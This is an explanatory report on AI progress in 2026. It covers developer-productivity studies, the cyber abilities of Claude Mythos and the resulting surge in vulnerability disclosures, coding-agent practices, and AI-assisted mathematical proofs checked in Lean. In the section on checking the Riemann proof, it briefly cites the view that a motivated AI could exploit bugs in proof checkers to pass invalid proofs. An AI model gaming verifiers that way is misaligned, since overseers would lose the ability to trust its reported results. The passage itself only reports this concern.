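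More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. He and colleagues found little sign that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. However, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but code that works now can still be hard to maintain later. The company set no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

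Demirer and colleagues followed output further, from writing code to publishing finished software. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who hadn't. They used the non-adopter's activity from exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all the tools they studied: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

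| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits is an average of individual percentage changes, which gives a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The effects were larger for less active developers, so total output across GitHub probably grew by less than 180%. The estimate for releases comes from a smaller group, because Demirer and colleagues could include only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption.

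They explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, and a value below 1 means the inputs are poor substitutes. In a standard model of this kind, if AI fully automates tasks that account for a share $s$ of spending, output can grow by a factor of at most

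$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25. At that value, if writing code accounts for half of spending, even unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%. The estimate reflects how people organised their work while agents were new. Companies could raise this limit by automating review, as the company He and colleagues studied was doing.

New apps became more common in most of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any store. That fits Karpathy's remark that agents mainly let him do more things rather than the same things faster. Many of those extra things are projects like Ashworth's, which are valuable to three people and don't show up in download counts.

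Most adopters in this study started before Opus 4.5 came out, so the study doesn't measure what changed in November. But Demirer and colleagues report that the tools' effects tracked the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models raised output for people already using agents.

### METR's experiments on developers

An experiment that METR ran from February to June 2025 is the best reason to distrust programmers' accounts of their own productivity. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 40%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

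This experiment tested early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show whether the agents available in December saved time. It does show that people can feel faster when they are slower, perhaps because watching an agent work is less tiring than typing. Statements like "I produce ten times as much" are therefore weak evidence. A claim about what someone did, such as Karpathy's that agents now wrote 80% of his code, is more trustworthy, because he could check it and didn't have to guess how long the work would have taken without agents.

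METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more developers from August 2025, but the design failed. In February, METR (2026) reported that more and more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who decline are likely to be the ones AI helps most. Suppose AI saves half the developers 40% of their time and the rest nothing, so the true average saving is 20%. If half of the first group refuse to take part, the measured average will be only about 13%.

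Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that posts claiming the new study found an 18% productivity boost have misread it, because METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable result. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Such tasks and developers are the most likely to be missing from the data, so 6% is probably too low.

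METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it warns that the data is "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement came in June, in November or gradually over the year.

The developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they had come to depend on the tools or to enjoy using them. It is better evidence of this than an enthusiastic post, because they gave up more by turning down a study. But it isn't evidence that the tools made them faster, since the developers in the first experiment liked working with AI too.

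## Was Claude Mythos a jump or a point on the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a jump in cybersecurity, probably equal to several months of ordinary progress. Its general ability was close to the existing trend. The evidence on software engineering is mixed, because the model was too strong for METR's tasks to measure it well.

### The restricted model and its public version

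Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

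Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to have time to repair important software first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software. It also promised them up to \$100 million of free use. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Outside tests matter more than the announcement, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

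The public first got access to a Mythos-class model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with more safeguards. It passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Constellation Research, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

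Three days after the launch, the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls that amounted to a ban, and users didn't get it back until 1 July (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*). Anthropic had to disable the model worldwide, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Most people have therefore never used Mythos Preview, and the version they could use blocked the skills that had made Mythos famous. Willison counts this class of model as a turning point mainly because of how well it solves other problems.

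### General ability

*Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues for continuity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, wrote it in response to the alarm on social media after METR published its result for Mythos in May. He accepted that Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models, but saw no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence. Citing a graph by another writer, Ramez Naam, he wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more than software.

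Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Mythos. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161, obtained by converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, and notes that it is probably slightly too high. Marcus's claim is easy to check by extending Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year from o1's score of 142.7 in December 2024. By the day of the Mythos announcement, 476 days later, that pace would have taken the record to

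$$142.7 + 14 \times \frac{476}{365} \approx 161.$$

So the estimate for Mythos is almost exactly on the trend line. Epoch's score for Fable 5 is better evidence because Epoch measured it directly. The same calculation predicts 163.3 for June, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. Even the top of its uncertainty interval, about 166, would put Fable 5 only two or three months ahead of the trend, so a much larger jump in general ability is unlikely.

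Mythos looks different on Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. Todd estimates that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on that version. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works as an agent, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

But the two charts also compare Mythos with different models. Anthropic's chart shows only Anthropic's models, while Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index. Catching up with the leaders would appear as a jump on Anthropic's own chart even if the field kept to its usual pace, and this seems to explain most of the jump in general ability.

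### METR's estimate

METR put the 50% time horizon of Mythos at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February. If horizons double every four months, two months should have brought the record to

$$12 \times 2^{2/4} \approx 17 \text{ hours.}$$

That is close to METR's figure. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) had predicted about 16 hours, using the relationship between earlier models' benchmark scores and their time horizons. These matches are weak support for continuity, because METR's interval is so wide that nearly any prediction would have matched.

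| Assumption about progress from February to April | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None at all | 12 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 15 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 17 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 19 hours |
| Six months of progress in two, at a four-month doubling time | 34 hours |

All five predictions fall inside the interval. Todd's own, 40 hours, does too.

The difficulty is again that METR's suite has few long tasks, and the longest takes 30 hours, according to Todd. If a model still succeeds on many of the longest tasks, its success rate falls to half only near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can greatly change the estimate of that point. METR therefore attached its warning about values above 16 hours on the day it added Mythos to its chart.

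The 50% horizon depends heavily on the slope ($\beta$) of METR's curve. If a model's 80% horizon is three hours, its 50% horizon is 12 hours with a slope of 1 and 30 hours with a slope of 0.6. Both curves give an 80% success rate at three hours and differ mainly on long tasks, where METR has the least data. METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, so its result may understate the capabilities of the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

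Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar because a model that fails half the time isn't reliable. He argued that if METR required 80% success, there would still be plenty of room left on its tasks. He was right about the room, since METR estimated the 80% horizon for Mythos at just over three hours, well within the range its tasks cover. But Mythos looks further ahead of the trend at 80% than at 50%.

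Todd put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour, so the figure roughly tripled in two months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, tripling takes nearly seven months. Todd thought Opus 4.6 was on the 80% trend or slightly below it, so a small part of the gain may be due to Opus 4.6's weak result.

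Todd had said in advance that this figure would be important to watch. He expected about six hours if Anthropic's index was a good guide, and METR's estimate was about half that. Adding Mythos to AISI's calculation shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. The 80% result therefore suggests a moderate jump in software engineering, perhaps a few months of progress. However, both METR figures come from one fitted curve and could share its errors.

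Marcus also suspected that much of the recent progress came from tools and harnesses rather than from the models. That may be true of coding products, but it is a poor explanation for the gains in AISI's cybersecurity tests, because every model there used the same simple harness and had the same limit on how much text it could process.

### Tests of cyber ability

The most widely reported evidence for a jump came from a simulated attack on a company network. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

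Going from no completions to three is weak evidence of a new ability, because each model made only ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, three successes in their 20 attempts would all belong to Mythos about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence because it uses every attempt, including the failures.

Full completion also exaggerates gradual progress, for the same reason as in the 50-step job. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$ and an attempt ends at the first step the model can't do. The average number of completed steps is then

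$$\frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

and the chance of finishing is $p^{32}$. An average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 implies about 97.6% and a 46% chance. On this simple model, Opus 4.6 should already have finished about twice in ten attempts. It probably didn't because some of the later steps were much harder than the earlier ones. A model that just manages the hardest step will then go from never finishing to sometimes finishing, even if its general improvement is modest.

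The underlying improvement was still fast. By this calculation, the error rate per step halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%, in the two months between the two models' releases, which roughly doubles the length of job a model can complete. Before Mythos, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so this was about twice the usual pace.

Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt in the comparison, so a larger token allowance doesn't explain the gain. But the same number of tokens costs more with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic priced at five times as much per token as Opus 4.5 once the free credits are used up. AISI also found that Mythos was still making more progress with more tokens when it reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a better result.

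The network in this test had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for triggering security alerts. The test therefore showed that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had never completed it, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, only 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and on this test it matched the version of Mythos that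 first made headlines.

AISI also measures time horizons on a separate set of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

How far above is unclear, because this test has the same problem as METR's. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the test difficult. AISI concluded that it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

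Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best estimate of the jump's size. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score, using the same method as its general index, and included newer tests that the leading models were not yet close to solving. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

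This score helps explain why people disagreed about whether Mythos was special. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos, and the two were very close. Others had used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum.

Epoch's score mostly measures one skill, turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence of a jump in that skill is strong, because the interval excludes zero and several benchmarks point the same way, although some of the results come from the companies themselves. Finding weaknesses is a different skill, and Epoch knew of no public benchmark for it that was still hard enough to compare the best models.

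### The vulnerability count

The main evidence on finding weaknesses is a count of published flaws. Software companies and security researchers report flaws to a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and most receive a severity rating. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity from 21 well-known organisations in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI (2026) later revised June's figure to about 1,550 and counted around 2,500 in July. Revisions to older entries also raised the pre-Mythos record from about 440 to 490, so June's count was a little more than three times the revised record and July's was about five times.

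This rise could come from a better model, from more searching with models that were already good enough, or from a change in what organisations publish and when.

Ability clearly contributed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after a first search with Mythos, compared with 22 from earlier work with Opus 4.6, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*. By late May, reviewers had also checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as high or critical, and confirmed 1,587 of them (91%). Epoch thinks this low rate of false alarms may be the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws, because experts spend a lot of time separating real problems from false ones.

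Other results suggest that earlier models could already find many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the examples Anthropic publicised. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is a hard test because those tools had already helped remove the easier flaws, but an exceptional new ability should have shown most clearly on such code.

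Effort to find flaws rose at the same time as models' ability to find them. Anthropic was offering up to \$100 million of free use, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how much its user spends. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion from AISI's results that defenders will need to spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers spend exploiting them. The difference between Mozilla's counts of 271 and 22 may also reflect spending, unless Mozilla searched equally hard both times. Measuring the model's contribution would require running Opus 4.6 and Mythos on the same code with the same budget.

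Disclosure practice affects the size and timing of the rise. The register dates each flaw by when an organisation published it, which can be long after someone found it. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629 of those flaws. Reporting habits can also change the count without any change in the ability to find flaws. When the Linux project began issuing its own reports in 2024, it filed thousands for routine bug fixes.

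Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows a smaller and less sudden rise across all organisations that report to the register. They reported an average of about 1,630 high- and critical-severity flaws a month in 2025, then 2,926 in March 2026 and 4,125 in June. The June count was two and a half times the 2025 average but only 1.4 times the March count, which came before the announcement. Some of Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos in March, so the model may have caused part of the rise by then. Mythos can't easily explain the December 2025 count of 2,227, which was higher than in any earlier month that year.

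The total then kept rising, reaching 8,491 in October. If ability had jumped once and effort had stayed steady, discoveries would more likely have surged and then declined as the easier flaws ran out. The continued growth suggests that more organisations were searching, with newer models, while publication slowly caught up with a backlog. Public access to Fable 5 can't have caused the growth in June, because Anthropic had blocked its use for security work and the model was unavailable for most of the month.

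The count is therefore good evidence that AI had begun to change how people find and repair software flaws, but much weaker evidence that Mythos itself was several times better at finding them.

### Why Mythos might have been ahead

Todd considers four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index and on tasks where models work as agents. The jump may have been a fluke, perhaps combined with some catching up. Anthropic may have increased the computation used for training by an unusually large amount. Models may have started to learn general skills that make long tasks much easier, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He finds the first two explanations most plausible.

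The price of Mythos is some evidence that it was a level jump. Todd takes the fivefold price increase as a sign that the model may be about five times as large as Anthropic's previous best. A company can make such an increase in size once and get results sooner than it otherwise would have, but it can't multiply its computing budget at that rate every few months.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's technical report, the company estimated that its rate of progress had risen to between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier level and attributed the increase to human research. A single jump can produce such ratios without a lasting change of pace. If Mythos delivered six months of progress in the two months after Opus 4.6, progress over those two months would be three times as fast as usual. Over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, with normal progress until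 February, it would be about 1.9 times as fast. The same four-month lead gives a smaller ratio over a longer period, so if later models return to the old rate, the ratio will keep falling towards 1.

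## Which later events of 2026 do different observers name?

Programmers looking back on 2026 name the models and working habits that let them hand over new kinds of work. Mathematicians name the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician and Claude produced in November. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky names the same proof as a warning sign. The mathematicians have much better evidence, because software has checked the proof step by step, whereas the programmers rely mostly on personal experience.

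### Willison's three inflection points

On 24 November 2026, exactly a year after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Willison argued that language models and coding agents had passed three inflection points in twelve months, and he used a different test for each.

The test for the coding agents of November 2025 is whether their first result is usually right. Before then, Willison hadn't used Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly speed him up. With Opus 4.5, it got most of his everyday coding problems right. He gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models similar credit. He reached this view in hindsight. When Opus 4.5 came out, he saw no clear difference between it and its predecessor.

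Willison's second inflection point is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, together with the models that have since matched it. These "Fable class" models can solve a problem by brute force if the user can define a goal and supply the necessary tools. When Willison asked Fable 5 to help with a display fault in Safari, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server on his computer. Later he traced a beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimetres by giving Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones. He also puts GPT-6 Astra in this class, and thinks Google's Gemini 4 Neon may belong there.

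Brute force can make a model far more useful even if it is no better at any single attempt. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, and the model can check whether it worked. A model that stops after five approaches will solve the problem 41% of the time, and one that tries up to 20 will solve it 88% of the time. The tools matter because they make that check possible, as the screenshots did in Safari. Brute force could explain why Fable 5 seemed like a new kind of model to Willison but stayed on trend on Epoch AI's index.

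The third inflection point, in September and October, concerns 3D modelling and games, and the test is whether a game is fun. In August, Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist. It looked like a game but played very badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did much better, though its version became dull after 90 seconds. Willison was somewhat relieved, and in a September talk he cited the example to reassure people that they still had a role. Then he gave Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, a strategy game he was building and told it to make the game a lot more fun. It spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

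The strategy game was a different project as well as a test of a different model, and Willison doesn't mention giving an earlier model the same instruction or 12 hours to carry it out. Some of the improvement may have come from letting an agent play and adjust a game for that long. He does have some outside support, since people at two later conferences showed him games he thought were worth playing.

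Willison can't decide whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth inflection point or just another small improvement. With its help he published eight releases of his open-source projects, Datasette and LLM, in three weeks, and solved problems he had been putting off for years. He thinks it would count as an inflection point if it can build any software a user can imagine and clearly describe.

Willison dates each of these turning points by what work he can hand over to a model, so they are all threshold effects. The gap shrank from 197 days between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 to 105 days between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, but that isn't evidence of faster progress, because he used different tests. Someone who counts each new kind of work as a turning point can find more turning points as models spread into more fields, even if the models improve at a constant rate.

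### New habits instead of new models

Thorsten Ball, a programmer at the coding-agent company Amp, thinks software development changed significantly three times in 2026, and he credits working practices rather than particular models. Amp moved all its development to remote computers. Its programmers began asking agents for "irrefutable proof" that their work was correct, which Ball considers the biggest change. They also let agents run the whole process of releasing software, including monitoring logs, turning on features and sending emails. An agent at Amp can do everything Ball can except write to the database.

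Asking for proof could matter as much as he claims. In the earlier delegation example, the user broke even when the agent succeeded half the time. If the agent supplies proof she can check quickly, cutting her share of the work from 30 minutes to 15, she breaks even when it succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent with a 36% chance of finishing the job would then become worth using.

These habits still need good models to be worthwhile. Ball lets agents release software because he thinks they have become too capable to treat as "smart typewriters". A company that tried this with the agents of early 2025 would probably have had more failures to fix. Companies also adopt the habits at different times, so two companies with the same model can date the change months apart.

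Ball's readers raised two good objections. One reader pointed out that passing tests can show that code works, but not that the agent chose the right structure for it. Another noted that turning on a feature can send live data through code that has never handled any. An agent could therefore damage the database even without direct access to it.

Ball also attributes programmers' strong disagreement about agents to differences in how much they have used them and what their employers allow. Some have used fewer than 100,000 tokens with the latest models and conclude that agents can't write code, while others have used billions in a week. Some work for companies that cap their spending at \$50 a week, or that make them wait for approval before fixing even a small annoyance. He expects the doubters to catch up within months. His explanation is plausible, but the cause could also run the other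 way, because people who find agents useful will use them more. Ball works for a company that benefits if people believe him.

### Mathematics from May to October

Mathematicians can check a claimed breakthrough more strictly than programmers can, because a proof is either valid or invalid. AI models produced several results in quick succession before the November proof. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

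In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but had found something new about prime numbers while trying. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and a third employee and Claude translated it into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The same month, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

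On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a \$1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem.

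Accounts differ on how much OpenAI proved. Understanding AI counts OpenAI's result as a solution to the Millennium problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes it as a solution to a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the article still listed only one of the seven Millennium problems as solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November.

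For some mathematicians, the speed of these results mattered more than any one of them. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) said he was planning a blog post on AI and mathematics when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had a formal proof in Lean. He tried again the following week, then heard the Navier–Stokes news. He finally wrote down some quick thoughts before bed because he expected another breakthrough if he waited.

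In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by Understanding AI's count, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". The number of results is a poor measure of their quality. The best single result that month, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, was a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis.

### What the Riemann Hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for some values of $s$ is the sum

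$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Here $s$ is a complex number. The sum converges only if the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other values. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

The position of the zeros limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If no zero has a real part greater than $\theta$, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate by at most about $x^{\theta} \log x$, apart from a constant factor. Before October, nobody had proved such a bound for any $\theta$ below 1. OpenAI's model proved it for ⅞, and the full hypothesis would give ½. For primes up to $10^{16}$, $x^{\theta}$ is $10^{14}$ when $\theta$ is ⅞ and $10^{8}$ when it is ½, so the full hypothesis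 would make the bound about a million times tighter.

Experts disagree about whether the October or the November result was the bigger step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the October result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the October result a "colossal shock" but the November one several orders of magnitude more shocking. They disagree partly because Aaronson is judging the results by their consequences, while Keating seems to be judging them by how hard they looked.

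### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note. He started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 of a similar hypothesis, in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on a curve. It builds a function with at most $D$ zeros, counting repeated ones, that has a zero repeated $m$ times at each point. The number of points, $N$, must then satisfy

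$$N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

Stepanov used derivatives to check that a zero repeats, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. Alpöge substituted a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition. Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum over primes and their powers up to $X$.

He gives both himself and Claude a large share of the credit. He says he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and led Claude to the right version of the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Because Claude had this guidance, the proof is not evidence that an AI could have solved the problem from a one-line request.

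The closest thing to a comparison is the August attempt, when Anthropic asked Claude for the same proof and Claude failed. But the model, the human guidance and probably the amount of computation all changed between August and November. Running the August model with Alpöge's November ideas would help show how much the model had improved. Outsiders can't do this because Anthropic hasn't released either version.

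### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. The mathematician James Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right when it came out, gave the same warning in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

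The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, therefore checked four things, which they set out the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann Hypothesis, and experts in number theory had examined the wording carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output file.
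3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools found that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

They concluded that they had full confidence in the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran his own check and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. His check also covered a generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions that mathematicians have proposed.

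The remaining doubt is whether the programs that checked the proof are reliable. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that people found a cluster of bugs in Lean and similar systems in 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them. He wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and that checker has itself been formally proved correct. He hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, several separately written programs would have to miss the same error, which is very unlikely.

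By 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results that had to be retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate. This is a good reason to give more weight to results formally checked in Lean than to the number of papers.

The length of the code was a poor measure of the argument's difficulty. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines by 25 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the short version the next day. Alpöge's claim that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages was a joke, and he later apologised for it.

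### A proof that few people understand

Mathematicians also want an explanation of why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account with help from several AI models, but it still lacks readable proofs of some intermediate results. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that mathematics is about asking why, and that the code doesn't explain why (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Neither criticism is a reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

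The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved two days after the announcement. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote these rules "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By early December he hadn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

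A person may also have come close to a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If it holds up, one mathematician could solve the problem without AI in 2026, so solving it would be a less clear sign that AI has gone beyond what people can do.

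### Results in computer science

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof of another well-known conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, compares two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent:

$$\det A = \sum_{\sigma} \operatorname{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}, \qquad \operatorname{per} A = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

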